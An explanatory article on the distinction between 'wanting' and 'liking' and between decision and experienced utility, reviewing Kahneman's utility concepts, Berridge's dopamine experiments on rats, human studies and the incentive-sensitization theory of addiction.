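# Wanting versus liking and decision utility versus experienced utility

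## What do wanting, liking, decision utility and experienced utility mean?

People often pursue things they do not enjoy and pass over things they would enjoy. Two research programmes study this gap. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues separate the pull of a reward (food, a drug, company, money), which they call "wanting", from the pleasure it gives, which they call "liking". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues separate the weight an outcome carries in a choice, its decision utility, from how good or bad it feels, its experienced utility. Both distinctions matter for working out what people want without asking them, as an economist might when valuing a medical treatment or an AI system might when learning from its users' clicks.

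### The patient with two toasters

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, explain the distinction between decision utility and experienced utility through an imaginary patient with profound amnesia. He has two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, so an onlooker can tell that it hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he expects nothing bad from either toaster and is indifferent between them.

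Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a choice, inferred from what a person chooses or pursues. For this patient, both toasters have the same decision utility. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels, and it differs greatly between the two toasters. Someone who had only a log of which toaster he used each morning would conclude that both served him equally well, but someone who watched his face would see the difference.

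Because of his amnesia, how a toaster feels doesn't affect which one he picks. In most people, memory connects the two. Kahneman and colleagues argue that his case is an extreme version of something common, because healthy people also choose by what they remember, and memory is a poor record of how things felt.

### From pleasure to choice

"Utility" originally meant something close to experienced utility. Jeremy Bentham, in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), defined it as an object's tendency to produce pleasure or happiness, or to prevent pain. He also thought that pleasure and pain both determine what people do and show what they ought to do, so he had little need for two words. Economists kept his usage through the nineteenth century and then gradually dropped it. They now infer utility from the choices they observe and use it to explain those choices.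 This relies on the assumption of revealed preference, which is that what people choose shows what they prefer.

Much of applied economics still uses the modern sense. Health economists, for example, score a state of health on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. According to *Deploying Experienced Utility in Health Economic Evaluation* (2025), they most often use the time trade-off method, asking people what share of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living in that state. A person who would give up two of ten remaining years to be rid of chronic back pain values life with back pain at 0.8. This figure comes from a hypothetical choice and doesn't measure how the pain feels from hour to hour. A growing number of psychologists and behavioural economists object to the practice.

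Economists had two standard arguments for leaving experience out of utility. The first was that nobody can observe or measure experience. The second was that measuring it is unnecessary, because rational people who care about how they feel will choose whatever feels best, so their choices already contain all the information there is.

Kahneman and colleagues reject the claim that experience can't be measured, citing psychophysics, the study of how sensations vary with physical stimuli. The loudness a person hears is as private as pain, but researchers can measure it because the curve relating reported loudness to physical intensity has much the same shape in different people. The same is true of the pleasantness of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Facial expressions and bodily signs can supplement what people report. These measures correlate imperfectly, and Kahneman and colleagues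 propose treating what the measures have in common as the measure of experience.

They also cite some evidence that an observer can do the measuring. In a study of colonoscopy, an often painful examination of the bowel, 53 patients gave no ratings during the procedure, and an observer estimated their discomfort every 60 seconds instead. A score built from these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own verdicts afterwards. That is a good result, but discomfort during a colonoscopy is strong and hard to hide. It is much less clear that an observer could do as well with someone mildly enjoying a magazine.

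The toaster example is a reply to the argument from rationality. The patient reasons perfectly well from what he knows and still fails to choose what feels best. Ordinary people can fail too. In an experiment with cold water, most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials because it had ended less badly. If experience is measured separately from choice, evidence can refute the claim that people maximise utility. Kahneman and colleagues expected the claim to be a good approximation in many situations and badly wrong in others.

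### One dinner, five utilities

Kahneman and colleagues need several terms where Bentham had one, because experiences extend over time and people also anticipate and remember them. To illustrate these terms, suppose Anna is thinking of trying a new restaurant on Friday. She rates how things feel on a scale from −10 to +10, where 0 is neither good nor bad.

On Monday Anna expects the dinner to be about a 6. That is its predicted utility, or how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel. She then turns down a free cinema ticket for the same evening and pays £60 in advance for the meal. An economist would infer the dinner's decision utility from those two choices. Predicted and decision utility usually move together, which makes them hard to tell apart. Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, concede that decision utility is the hardest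 of these quantities to isolate. But the two can differ, since Anna might expect to enjoy the film more and still book the restaurant.

On Friday she waits 40 minutes for her table, mildly bored, at −1. She eats for 70 minutes at +3, then spends the last 10 minutes on a superb dessert, at +8. Each number is an instant utility, which measures how good or bad a moment feels and is recorded at that moment. Researchers collect these numbers with a sliding knob that people move as their feelings change, or with a beeper that prompts them to report at intervals.

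Total utility is the sum of instant utility over the whole length of the episode. For the dinner it is 40 × (−1) + 70 × 3 + 10 × 8, or 250. In general, if $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$ and the episode lasts until $T$,

$$U = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt.$$

The idea of experienced utility predates the term: in 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously plot a person's level of pleasure as a curve, and he equated the amount of happiness with the area between the curve and the zero line.

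On Saturday a friend asks how it was, and Anna says it was an 8. That is remembered utility, a person's later overall evaluation of a past episode. It doesn't necessarily rise or fall with the total. According to the peak-end rule, a finding from Kahneman's experiments, remembered utility is close to the average of an episode's most intense moment and its last. Anna's dessert was both the most intense moment and the last, so the rule gives 8. If she had waited 80 minutes instead of 40, equally bored, the total would have dropped from 250 to 210, but the rule would still give 8. Berridge and Aldridge note that people generally expect a reward to be about as good as they remember it, so remembered utility matters for the future.

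### Why add up the moments?

Total utility differs in kind from the other quantities. Nobody feels 250 of anything. It is a standard for judging an episode as a whole, and Kahneman and colleagues derive it from axioms, which lets a reader see what accepting it involves. They start from three:

- Adding a stretch of neutral experience, such as an uneventful walk home, leaves total utility unchanged.
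- Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
- Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Together with some technical conditions, these hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by $\int v(u(t))\,dt$, where $v$ is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to 0. The function $v$ is needed because a rating of 8 may not be twice as good as a rating of 4. If equal steps in rating are worth the same, so that going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8, $v$ drops out and the plain sum is correct. The arithmetic for Anna's dinner relied on this assumption.

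The zero also has to be real, since it determines whether making an episode longer makes it better or worse. Kahneman and colleagues compare it with temperature. A person who keeps one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water will eventually report that both feel neither hot nor cold. Different water temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling, and they think the same is true of "neither pleasant nor unpleasant".

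The theory adds up how Anna feels at each moment, so the order of the moments makes no difference to the total. The order of the courses can still matter, because it can change how she feels. If eating caramel first spoils the fish, the fish gets a lower rating when she eats it, and the sum includes that loss. Each moment's rating must therefore reflect every effect that earlier and later events have on it.

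Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has already identified experienced utility as a relevant standard, and they do not assume that it always is. If Anna had gone to the restaurant to comfort a friend, low total experienced utility would hardly show that she should have stayed at home.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Berridge's terms "wanting" and "liking" describe processes in the brain. In *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, a theoretical paper from outside Berridge's group, Dayan (2022) explains that the quotation marks distinguish these more precise quantities from the words' blurry everyday meanings and from what people can report when asked.

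"Liking" in quotation marks is the brain's immediate pleasure reaction to a reward, which need not be conscious. Researchers can observe it in behavior. Human infants and rats both stick out their tongues rhythmically at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Liking without quotation marks is the conscious feeling of pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, suggest that further brain mechanisms ordinarily turn the reaction into the feeling, and that the reaction can sometimes occur without it. Whether an unfelt reaction should be called pleasure is partly a matter of definition, but it can affect behavior. Berridge, in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), describes thirsty people who saw angry faces too briefly to notice them. They poured and drank less of a drink than after neutral faces, though their ratings of their own mood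 did not change.

"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the motivational pull that dopamine-related brain systems give to a reward and its cues. It need not be conscious. A cue is something, such as a sight, sound or thought, that a person has previously experienced together with a reward and that can trigger "wanting". Suppose Anna plans to skip dessert. When a waiter wheels the dessert trolley past and she smells caramel, she feels a very strong pull for a minute, which fades once the trolley is gone. Such short peaks are typical of "wanting", and bodily states such as hunger make them higher.

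Cognitive wanting is the ordinary kind, a conscious desire for a particular outcome. Anna had it on Monday, when no food was in sight. It depends on memory and on beliefs about what will happen. "Wanting" can conflict with it. Berridge and Aldridge mention crack cocaine users who search the kitchen floor for white crumbs that look like the drug, even when they know the crumbs are sugar.

| | Need not be conscious | Conscious |
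|---|---|---|
| **Pull** | "Wanting" (incentive salience): a surge of motivation towards a reward or its cue | Cognitive wanting: a desire for an outcome one has in mind |
| **Pleasure** | "Liking": the brain's immediate pleasure reaction | Liking: a feeling of pleasure that one can report |

Most of the time all four agree. Anna wanted the dessert in both senses, and it was the best part of her evening. Berridge claims, primarily on the basis of experiments with rats, that the pull and the pleasure depend on partly separate brain systems, so one can change without the other. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), Edmund Rolls, another neuroscientist, treats liking and wanting as normally two aspects of a single reward value. If an animal has an even chance of getting juice worth 1, the value that motivates it beforehand is 0.5, and the value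 of the juice once it arrives is 1. The two numbers differ only because one comes before the outcome and the other after it. Some of this disagreement is about words, since Rolls defines liking by ratings of pleasantness and wanting by willingness to act, and Berridge defines both differently. The rest is a factual disagreement about how often the pull and the pleasure separate, and why.

The two sets of terms are similar. Dayan calls decision utility "close to" "wanting" and hedonic utility close to "liking", but Berridge and Aldridge suggest that "wanting" may be only one component of decision utility.

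### Working out what people want without asking

An observer who does not ask people what they want has to infer it from what they do or how they seem to feel. Many AI systems are in this position. A platform can record engagement, such as clicks, session length and return visits, and a program can use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's goals from its observed behaviour. Both rely on behaviour, as in the log of toaster use, and behaviour reflects "wanting" and mistaken predictions as well as considered desires. A system that reads faces, voices or heart rates relies on affect, like the onlooker in the kitchen. It gets at best an estimate of instant utility, with no direct sign of what the person is trying to achieve. Asking is also imperfect, because people's ideas of what they ought to feel can distort their accounts of what they do feel. The choice between behaviour and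 affect matters mainly when they disagree, because it then determines which quantity the observer treats as what the person wants.

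## How did experiments on animals separate wanting from liking?

In the 1980s most neuroscientists who studied reward believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger, produces pleasure. The relevant dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send fibres forward to the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain that includes the neostriatum and the nucleus accumbens. In the best-known version of the pleasure theory, the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that signals from the senses turn into "the hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria or 'yumminess'" at dopamine synapses.

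Good evidence supported the idea. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate dopamine neurons. Rats on drugs that block dopamine work less for food, and clumsiness doesn't fully explain why. Rats that lose nearly all their dopamine starve with food in front of them unless someone feeds them through a tube, although they can still walk, chew and swallow.

Robinson and Berridge both believed at first that dopamine produces pleasure. If it does, dopamine neurons should be most active while an animal is eating. Destroying them should make sugar taste dull or even nasty, and stimulating them should make it taste better. Experienced users of cocaine or amphetamine should also enjoy the drug more and need less of it, because repeated doses can make the dopamine system more reactive. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), Robinson and Berridge point out that nobody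 thought this described addiction.

Early evidence conflicted with the prediction about timing. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) reviews recordings that Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues made from monkeys. At first the monkeys' dopamine neurons fired when a tasty liquid reached the mouth. After a light had come on many times before the food, the neurons fired at the light and often didn't fire at the food. In another recording, neurons in rats became more active over the 40 seconds before the rat pressed a lever for heroin, then less active once the drug was in its body.

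A defender of the pleasure hypothesis could argue that the light itself had become pleasant. Some of the monkeys had also gone through 10,000 to 30,000 trials, enough to turn a response into a habit with little feeling. Several studies that used a slower chemical method found no rise in dopamine before the reward arrived. Berridge and Robinson concede that recordings like these can't settle the question.

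To find out how dopamine affects pleasure, researchers had to change dopamine and measure the effect on pleasure. Animal researchers usually measured how hard a rat worked for a food, how much it ate and which of two foods it picked. These are all measures of pursuit. Researchers inferred pleasure from them by assuming that animals want things exactly as much as they like them, much as economists assume that choices reveal preferences. They could not have used these measures alone to discover that a rat wanted a food without liking it.

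### The taste reactivity test

In 1978, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren described a different kind of measure, the taste reactivity test. A surgeon fits a thin tube that runs from inside a rat's mouth, beside the upper molars, to the top of its head. After the rat recovers, an experimenter puts it in a chamber with a transparent floor and connects the tube to a pump. The pump delivers a millilitre of liquid into its mouth over one minute, while a camera films the rat's face in a mirror under the floor. Someone then scores the film in slow motion, sometimes frame by frame.

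Sugar water makes a rat stick out its tongue rhythmically, push it out sideways and lick its paws. Quinine, which is very bitter, makes it gape, shake its head, rub its chin and flail its forelegs. The scorer adds up the positive and negative reactions separately. The scorer counts every gape, but counts paw licking in five-second blocks and rhythmic tongue movements in two-second blocks so that one long bout doesn't dominate the total.

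Human babies make different facial expressions for sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they could have learned to fake expressions for other people. Apes and monkeys make similar expressions, and the more distantly related a species is to us, the less its expressions resemble ours.

Researchers think the test measures pleasure rather than appetite because the rat can't choose, approach or work for the liquid, and reacts only after tasting it. The reactions also change under the same conditions that change how pleasant people say a taste is. Hunger makes sweet things more pleasant to people and increases rats' positive reactions to them, and a full stomach does the reverse. A shortage of salt makes salty tastes more pleasant to people, and rats' reactions change in the same way. People who fall ill after eating a food often find it disgusting from then on, and so do rats.

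### Rats without dopamine

Berridge and Terry Robinson, a colleague at Michigan, reported in 1989 that rats with severe dopamine loss stopped eating but reacted normally to sweet, sour and bitter tastes. The result surprised them, but it didn't rule out a role for dopamine in pleasure. The rats had lost only 85% of their dopamine on average, and nobody had measured how much remained in the nucleus accumbens, so they might still have had enough to feel pleasure.

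So Berridge and Robinson tried again with larger dopamine losses. They injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a poison that kills dopamine neurons, at a point where the fibres bound for the accumbens and the neostriatum run close together. Ten control rats got an injection without the poison. They fed the poisoned rats through a tube and excluded any that began to eat again, because they wanted to know whether "liking" could survive when "wanting" was gone. Twelve rats ate nothing on their own throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after the operation.

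The dopamine loss varied from rat to rat, although summaries of the study usually give it as 98 to 99%. Eight of the 12 rats had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in the neostriatum but an average of only 85% in the accumbens. Only three rats had lost more than 99% in both places.

The 12 rats reacted to sugar much as the controls did, and they reacted more positively to strong sugar water than to weak. The eight with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum made more positive reactions than the controls, an average of 5.9 against 3.3, which is the opposite of what the pleasure hypothesis predicts. That difference disappeared in the three rats with the greatest losses. Reactions to quinine were also normal.

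The brainstem can produce these facial movements unaided, so it was still possible that losing dopamine had cut the face off from the forebrain and left only a reflex, which would not be evidence of pleasure. The second experiment tested this with a kind of learning that needs the forebrain. The rats tasted an unfamiliar sweet mixture and then got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Normal rats come to gape at such a taste, but rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem don't. After three pairings, the rats without dopamine reacted with as much disgust as the controls. The three rats with the greatest losses all showed more disgust than before, although one also made as many positive reactions as at the start.

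The forebrain was therefore still influencing the rats' facial reactions. The result also shows that a rat can learn a new dislike with almost no dopamine, which counts against a different theory that dopamine's function is to help animals learn the value of things. Berridge and Robinson didn't test whether rats with so little dopamine can learn a new liking.

A third experiment used diazepam, the tranquilliser sold as Valium, which makes normal rats react more positively to sugar. It had the same effect in seven dopamine-depleted rats. In the three that had lost the most dopamine, the average number of positive reactions rose from 4.65 to 14.3, although with so few animals the rise wasn't statistically significant.

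These groups were small, so a modest loss of pleasure could have gone unnoticed. But the rats had stopped eating altogether. If that was because food no longer gave them any pleasure, the loss should have been large and easy to see.

The rats could still move. They made the same tongue and paw movements as other rats when they tasted something, and rats with this kind of damage groom themselves at least as much as normal rats do. The problem can be narrow. In one experiment, rat pups on dopamine-blocking drugs swallowed a normal amount of sugar water when it flowed into their mouths through a tube, but drank less than usual when they lay in it and had to lower their heads to lap it up.

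Some results suggested that blocking dopamine does reduce liking. Parker and colleagues found that pimozide, a dopamine blocker, gradually reduced rats' positive reactions when a sweet taste lasted more than a few minutes. A later joint study did not replicate the evidence of lost pleasure, although rats on the drug struggled to keep up a vigorous reaction for minutes at a time.

*Dopamine in the Brain* (2015) describes mice genetically engineered to make no dopamine, which avoids the need for poison or surgery. After a dose of caffeine, which gets them moving without dopamine, these mice could learn where to find food in a T-shaped maze. They showed this learning on a later day, when the drug L-dopa had restored their dopamine. The experimenters concluded that mice can like rewards and learn about them without dopamine but need it to seek them. This evidence on liking is less direct than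 Berridge and Robinson's because it comes from behaviour in a maze.

### Adding dopamine

Destroying dopamine removes "wanting" but not "liking". If the two are separate, it should also be possible to increase "wanting" without changing "liking".

An electric current through the lateral hypothalamus, a region that dopamine fibres pass through, makes a rat eat eagerly. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used the taste reactivity test to check whether rats eat more because the current makes food taste better. The current did not increase positive reactions and, if anything, the rats showed more signs of disgust. Because the current affects many systems besides dopamine, this result alone can't show that dopamine is responsible.

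Similarly, mice bred with excess dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards, but they don't react to the taste as if it were better. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), a review of research on the loss of pleasure, concludes that changing dopamine reliably alters how keenly animals pursue food but doesn't reliably change "liking" in animals or people.

Cindy Wyvell ran the most informative of these experiments in Berridge's laboratory. She tested whether extra dopamine makes a cue motivate a rat more strongly. A rat can also press a lever for sugar because it expects sugar, because the pellet it has just eaten increased its appetite, or because past pellets made pressing a habit. Her design separated the cue's effect from these other reasons.

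1. **Lever training.** The rat learns that pressing one of two levers sometimes produces a sugar pellet. Pellets come at irregular intervals, so it learns to keep pressing. The other lever does nothing.
2. **Cue training.** On other days the levers don't move. A light comes on for 30 seconds, and then three pellets arrive free. The rat learns that the light means sugar, but it never presses a lever while the light is on.
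3. **Injection.** Before each test, the experimenter injects either salt water or amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. Amphetamine makes dopamine neurons release more dopamine.
4. **Test.** The levers work again for half an hour, but no sugar comes. Every few minutes the light comes on for 30 seconds, whatever the rat is doing.

The test includes no sugar, so the rat has nothing to enjoy and no pellet to strengthen its habit of pressing. Pressing doesn't turn the light on either, so the light can't act as a reward for pressing. The rat's pressing between lights reflects its ordinary expectation that pressing brings sugar, and any extra pressing while the light is on shows how much the light motivates it.

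The light made rats press more even when they had received salt water instead of amphetamine. Berridge and Aldridge report that amphetamine quadrupled this cue-triggered pressing. The extra pressing faded within a minute of the light going off, though the drug was active for the whole session. Between lights, amphetamine hardly changed pressing on the sugar lever and slightly increased pressing on the useless lever, which looks like general restlessness. When the light came on, the extra effort went to the sugar lever. The light had no such effect on rats that had received light and sugar at unrelated times.

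Wyvell then gave the same doses to a separate group of rats and let them taste a mixture of sugar and quinine. Amphetamine didn't increase their positive reactions at any dose, and the trend was slightly downwards. The two measures came from different rats, which is a limitation, but the drug, doses and brain region were the same.

Berridge and Aldridge think amphetamine is unlikely to have made the rats expect better sugar, because higher expectations should have made them press harder for the whole half hour. Wyvell also found the same pattern in rats that had received amphetamine earlier but had gone ten days without it, so the exaggerated response to cues can evidently outlast the drug.

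Another possibility is that dopamine controls how much effort an animal will spend, not how attractive a reward seems. *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) describes work by John Salamone and colleagues on rats that choose between foods. When both foods are freely available, changing dopamine doesn't change which one a rat prefers. When the better food takes work to get, extra dopamine makes the rat more willing to do the work. A general willingness to work doesn't explain why Wyvell's rats pressed so much harder only when the light was on, but Salamone's results also don't support the idea that dopamine makes food taste better.

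Rolls regards liking and wanting as normally two aspects of one reward value, but he accepts that changing dopamine can separate them. He notes in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that cases of separation often involve artificial interference with the dopamine system. The experiments with poison, electrodes and amphetamine fit that description. They show that a brain can produce wanting without liking, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in animals without such interference.

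Wise eventually withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure. Robinson and Berridge date the wider change of opinion to the 2000s, when it became clear that dopamine neurons often respond more to cues than to rewards, and studies of people began to support the same conclusion. The older idea persists even among specialists. In 2016 the addiction researcher Nora Volkow and her colleagues were still linking weaker dopamine signals to a reduced sensitivity to pleasure.

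### Hedonic hotspots

To find what produces "liking" if dopamine doesn't, Berridge's group injected droplets of various drugs at different points in rats' brains and then ran the taste reactivity test. They found a few small areas, which they call hedonic hotspots, where the right drug makes rats show more positive reactions to a sweet taste. A rat's hotspot is about a cubic millimetre. Berridge and Aldridge estimate that a human's might be closer to a cubic centimetre, if hotspots grow in proportion to the brain.

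One hotspot is in the nucleus accumbens and another is in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. Injecting DAMGO, a drug that acts on the same receptors as morphine, into either one doubles or triples the number of positive reactions to sugar. Researchers have since found other hotspots in the cortex and the brainstem.

Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, report another hotspot, in a region at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. Three drugs increased positive reactions to sugar when injected into the inner front part of this region. In the outer part, none of them did, and DAMGO slightly reduced positive reactions. The drugs caused no positive reactions before the rats were given sugar, so they seem to strengthen an existing pleasure rather than create one.

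Opioid signals in a hotspot may not be necessary for ordinary "liking", either. Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler (2018), in *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, studied anandamide, a chemical the brain makes that resembles the active ingredient of cannabis. Anandamide in the accumbens hotspot increased "liking", and naloxone, which blocks opioids, prevented the increase. But naloxone by itself left reactions to sugar unchanged. So removing opioid signals from this hotspot does no more damage to normal "liking" than removing dopamine does, although extra opioid stimulation there increases "liking" and extra dopamine doesn't.

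Much of the hotspot research comes from Berridge's laboratory and its former members, but a Zurich group has now reported something similar in another species. *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot* (Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues, 2026) locates a hotspot for pleasure-driven eating towards the front of the accumbens shell in mice. Eating reflects "wanting" as well as "liking", though, so evidence about feeding can't replace evidence from taste reactions.

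Hotspot injections also increase "wanting". Rats with DAMGO in a hotspot seek out food and eat about three times as much as usual. Better taste is probably not the only reason. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) lists opioid stimulation of the accumbens, alongside dopamine stimulation, among the manipulations that strengthen the pull of cues, such as a light or a tone, which have no taste to improve. A cue with this pull attracts the animal, becomes something it will work for and sets off bursts of effort to get the reward. Murata and Berridge describe the hotspots as embedded in larger circuits that can generate "wanting", which would help to explain why one injection increases both "liking" and "wanting".

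| What the experimenter does | Pursuit of food | Positive reactions to a sweet taste |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys dopamine neurons | Stops | Unchanged |
| Runs a current through the lateral hypothalamus | Rises | No rise |
| Injects amphetamine into the accumbens | Rises while the cue is present | No rise |
| Injects an opioid into a hotspot | Rises | Double or triple |

Experimenters can increase "wanting" without changing "liking", but none of these methods increases "liking" alone in a rat whose dopamine system works. The closest result came from the rats without dopamine that got diazepam. They reacted more positively to sugar although they had eaten nothing voluntarily for four weeks. A rise in pursuit is therefore weak evidence of a rise in pleasure, although a rise in pleasure will usually come with more pursuit.

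### Are the reactions pleasure or reflexes?

These conclusions depend on interpreting the rat's face correctly, and there is good reason to doubt that a face can reveal pleasure. Rats whose forebrain is disconnected from the brainstem still make the facial reactions, and so do babies born without most of the forebrain. Because the reactions require so little of the brain, they seem to be reflexes, like the knee jerk.

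Berridge and Robinson accept that the brainstem generates the movements but argue that in a healthy animal the forebrain decides which ones occur. The same rat can react in opposite ways to the same taste, whereas a simple reflex ties one response to one stimulus. A rat gapes at sugar after sugar has been followed by illness, and a rat short of salt sticks out its tongue at very salty water, which rats normally find disgusting. Changes confined to the forebrain also have large effects. Morphine in the accumbens increases positive reactions, while damage to the ventral pallidum makes even sugar disgusting.

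Nader and colleagues suggested that the reactions might track how something tastes rather than how pleasant it is. Sugar that has made a rat ill might come to taste bitter, and gaping would then be a normal response to the changed taste. Berridge and Robinson reply that people who came to dislike a sweet food after an illness say it tastes as sweet as before but is now unpleasant. Hungry people also find sweet things more pleasant without finding them sweeter. Berridge and Robinson concede, however, that a shortage of salt may change how strong salt tastes.

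Wise had a different doubt, that the test shows only whether a rat is willing to swallow. But rats' facial reactions don't always match their swallowing. Rats that are short of salt normally drink salty water eagerly. After damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation, they don't drink it or swallow more of it when it flows into their mouths, yet their positive facial reactions to the taste increase as usual. Undamaged rats that have eaten their fill also refuse more food without showing disgust.

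These replies make a strong case that the reactions reflect how the brain evaluates a taste. It is harder to establish whether the rat feels anything. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for tracing fear circuits in rats, now argues that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that only verbal reports are reliable evidence of one. By that standard, a rat's reaction to sugar is not reliable evidence that it feels pleasure.

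Berridge answers in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that nobody can be certain what another person feels either, so it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals. He adds that words can mislead too, since a computer program might talk movingly about sunsets and feel nothing. In the 1970s, some people told their troubles to ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and found its scripted replies very sensitive.

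This is a reasonable defence of studying "liking" in quotation marks, but it doesn't show that a rat without dopamine still enjoys sugar in the ordinary sense. Berridge and Robinson say the test doesn't measure subjective pleasure, so the experiments are evidence about experienced utility only if "liking" and felt pleasure normally go together. The test also works only for tastes, so it can't measure how much a rat enjoys cocaine or the company of other rats. People can rate such experiences in words, including people who have taken dopamine-blocking drugs or lost dopamine to Parkinson's disease.

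## Does the separation hold in people?

Human studies can test whether dopamine affects felt pleasure, but researchers can't destroy a volunteer's dopamine neurons. Instead, they use mild drugs and special diets, or study patients whose dopamine systems have already changed because of disease, medication or electrodes.

### Lowering and raising dopamine

The mildest way to lower dopamine in people is with an amino acid drink. The body makes dopamine from phenylalanine and tyrosine, two amino acids it normally gets from protein. *Dopamine Precursor Depletion Influences Pain Affect Rather than Pain Sensation* describes the procedure. Volunteers eat less than 10 grams of protein the day before and fast from midnight. In the morning they drink a mixture of amino acids in about 400 ml of water, with fruit or flower syrup to make it bearable. One version contains all the essential amino acids,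 and the other tastes the same but lacks phenylalanine and tyrosine. For some hours after someone drinks the second version, their brain makes less dopamine.

The drink that lowers dopamine reduces both craving and effort. According to the review *Pharmacological Treatments for Cocaine Craving*, it weakened the craving triggered by drug cues and the craving that follows a dose of cocaine. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment in which 47 smokers who had gone without cigarettes worked for tobacco, with each reward requiring more effort than the last. The light smokers had smoked no more than five cigarettes a day for under a year, and the heavy smokers had smoked at least ten a day for five years or more. Both groups gave up sooner after the drink.

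Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which a dopamine-lowering drink reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including a drug, but not how much they liked them. The drink removes only part of the brain's dopamine for part of a day, so these studies can't show that people would still feel pleasure with almost no dopamine.

Parkinson's disease comes closer to the rat experiments because it kills dopamine neurons. Patients still give normal ratings to the taste of sugar and of chocolate or vanilla milkshakes, even when they are apathetic about these and other rewards. But the disease usually damages the dopamine supply to the nucleus accumbens less than the supply to the rest of the striatum, so the normal ratings have the same weakness as the results from most of the poisoned rats.

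Parkinson's patients who aren't taking medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. But up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or use of pornography. Some patients crave L-dopa, the drug that replaces their missing dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like L-dopa more than other patients do. In a brain-imaging study, the patients whose dopamine rose most after a dose also reported the most compulsive wanting of the drug, but not the most liking. This is some of the best human evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because the urges start after a known change in dopamine signalling.

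### Working for a drug that people can't feel

Marian Fischman let cocaine users in the laboratory press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to have any detectable effect on the heart or circulation. The users reported no pleasure or arousal and said that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. When asked to reconcile these facts, Fischman replied that users "often insist that they were sampling equally", although the data showed that they were choosing cocaine. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a small dose of morphine that they called a placebo, but did not work for a real placebo.

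Robinson and Berridge interpret these results as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. The results show that people can pursue something without knowing they prefer it. They are weaker evidence that "wanting" can occur without "liking", since "liking" in Berridge's sense need not be conscious either. The small dose might have caused a pleasure reaction too faint to notice, and nobody measured the users' facial reactions. A person might also report a very slight effect as "nothing" on a form and still respond to it over many presses.

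### Patients who stimulated their own brains

Two patients often appear in discussions of wanting without liking. The New Orleans psychiatrist Robert Heath described the first, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and depression, in 1972 under the code B-19. Heath implanted electrodes in the man's brain and gave him a button that sent a current to the septal region, near the nucleus accumbens. B-19 pressed it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him.

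Heath thought the current was intensely pleasurable, and he recorded that B-19 spoke of pleasure, alertness, warmth and sexual arousal. Berridge and Kringelbach doubt that the electrode gave B-19 much pleasure. They suggest that it mainly made him want to press the button again and want sex.

Russell Portenoy and his colleagues described the second patient in 1986. She was a middle-aged woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that the current also caused erotic feelings, and she came to stimulate herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and family. The finger she used on the control dial developed an ulcer. At times she begged other people to keep the device from her, then demanded it back. The erotic feelings never led to orgasm and often came with anxiety.

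The evidence from both cases is limited. The doctors who treated the patients also wrote the reports, and they didn't publish moment-by-moment ratings of pleasure. Heath was using the stimulation to try to make a gay man heterosexual, so he had a reason to describe its effects as pleasurable. An electrode also excites any fibres near it, so neither report can show which chemical was responsible. Portenoy's case is more convincing because the patient asked other people to stop her. Her request shows a conflict between what she felt driven to do and what she wanted on reflection, but she may still have felt pleasure, and her doctors thought she did.

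### Addiction

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge used the separation to explain addiction. Their incentive-sensitization theory has three steps:

1. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues. This change is called sensitization, and it is the opposite of tolerance.
2. Sensitization lasts for months or years after the person stops using the drug.
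3. Dopamine produces "wanting", especially in response to cues, but not "liking".

If all three are true, cues will trigger stronger and stronger "wanting" as an addiction develops, even if the drug doesn't become more enjoyable. The urges depend heavily on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette for most of a long flight, but the craving starts near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

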